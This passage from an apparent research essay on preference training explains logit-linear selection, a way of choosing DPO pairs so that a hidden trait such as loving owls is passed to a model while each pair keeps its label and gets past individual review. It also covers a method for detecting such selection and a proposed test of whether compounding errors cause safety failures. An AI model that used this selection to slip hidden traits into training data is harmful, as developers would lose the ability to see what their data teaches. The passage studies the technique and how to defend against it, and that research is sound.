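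Someone who selects the pairs can also produce the effect. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced a method called logit-linear selection, which takes an existing preference dataset and an instruction $s$, such as one to love owls. Apart from a correction for length, it gives each pair the score

$$w=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

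The score $w$ measures how much more the instruction favors the chosen response than the rejected one. If the instruction doubles the probability of the chosen response and leaves that of the rejected one unchanged, $w$ is 0.69. The method keeps only the pairs with the highest scores.

The DPO loss shows why this can work. A policy that always behaved as if it had received the instruction would have a reward margin of exactly $\beta w$ on each pair. Selecting pairs with high $w$ therefore selects those where this behavior lowers the loss most. The instruction appears nowhere in the data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the method to Stack Exchange, HH-RLHF and other public datasets and keeps every pair's original label, so a reviewer who checked the pairs individually would find nothing changed.

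Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a method for detecting such a selection. The method keeps the model's weights frozen and searches for an instruction that lowers the training loss on the dataset, then has the model put that instruction into words. It reliably recovered the idea behind the selection, and on number sequences it named the hidden animal in 18 of 20 runs. A developer could use it to check a dataset before training. But the preference data in these tests had been selected deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary preference data carries a hidden trait by accident.

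### Which mechanism has been shown

Shortcut learning, hidden transfer and compounding error can all make a model less safe, but they require different evidence.

| Mechanism | How the failure arises | Evidence in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | The policy learns to recognize the preferred source instead of what makes a response safe | Likely in pairs labeled by source, but nobody has identified the cue and removed it |
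| Hidden transfer | Many small differences between responses favor a trait that no single pair shows | Shown for animal preferences passed on through labels, but not for safety failures from ordinary preference data |
| Compounding error | An early mistake leads to a prefix from which the policy makes further mistakes | Not shown as the cause of a safety failure |

The attack rates that Wang and colleagues report don't depend on compounding error. A policy can comply in its first sentence, before it has made any mistakes, as it does in the harmful answers they print as examples. They also grade whole responses, so their measure can't show whether an early mistake made later ones more likely. Dubiński and colleagues found a stronger link between off-policy data and bad behavior, but that behavior depends on the prompt, and they didn't test whether it depends on earlier mistakes in the response.

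Errors could still compound after a response has begun to comply with a harmful request, because the policy may have rarely seen a refusal that begins halfway through an answer. A restart test could check this by having copies of one model, trained on data from different sources, answer the same requests both from scratch and from the same compliant opening. If the copies are equally safe from scratch, but those trained on other models' responses return to a refusal less often after the compliant opening, the data has affected recovery. If the copies differ in how often they begin to comply from scratch, at least part of the failure happens before there is any error to compound.
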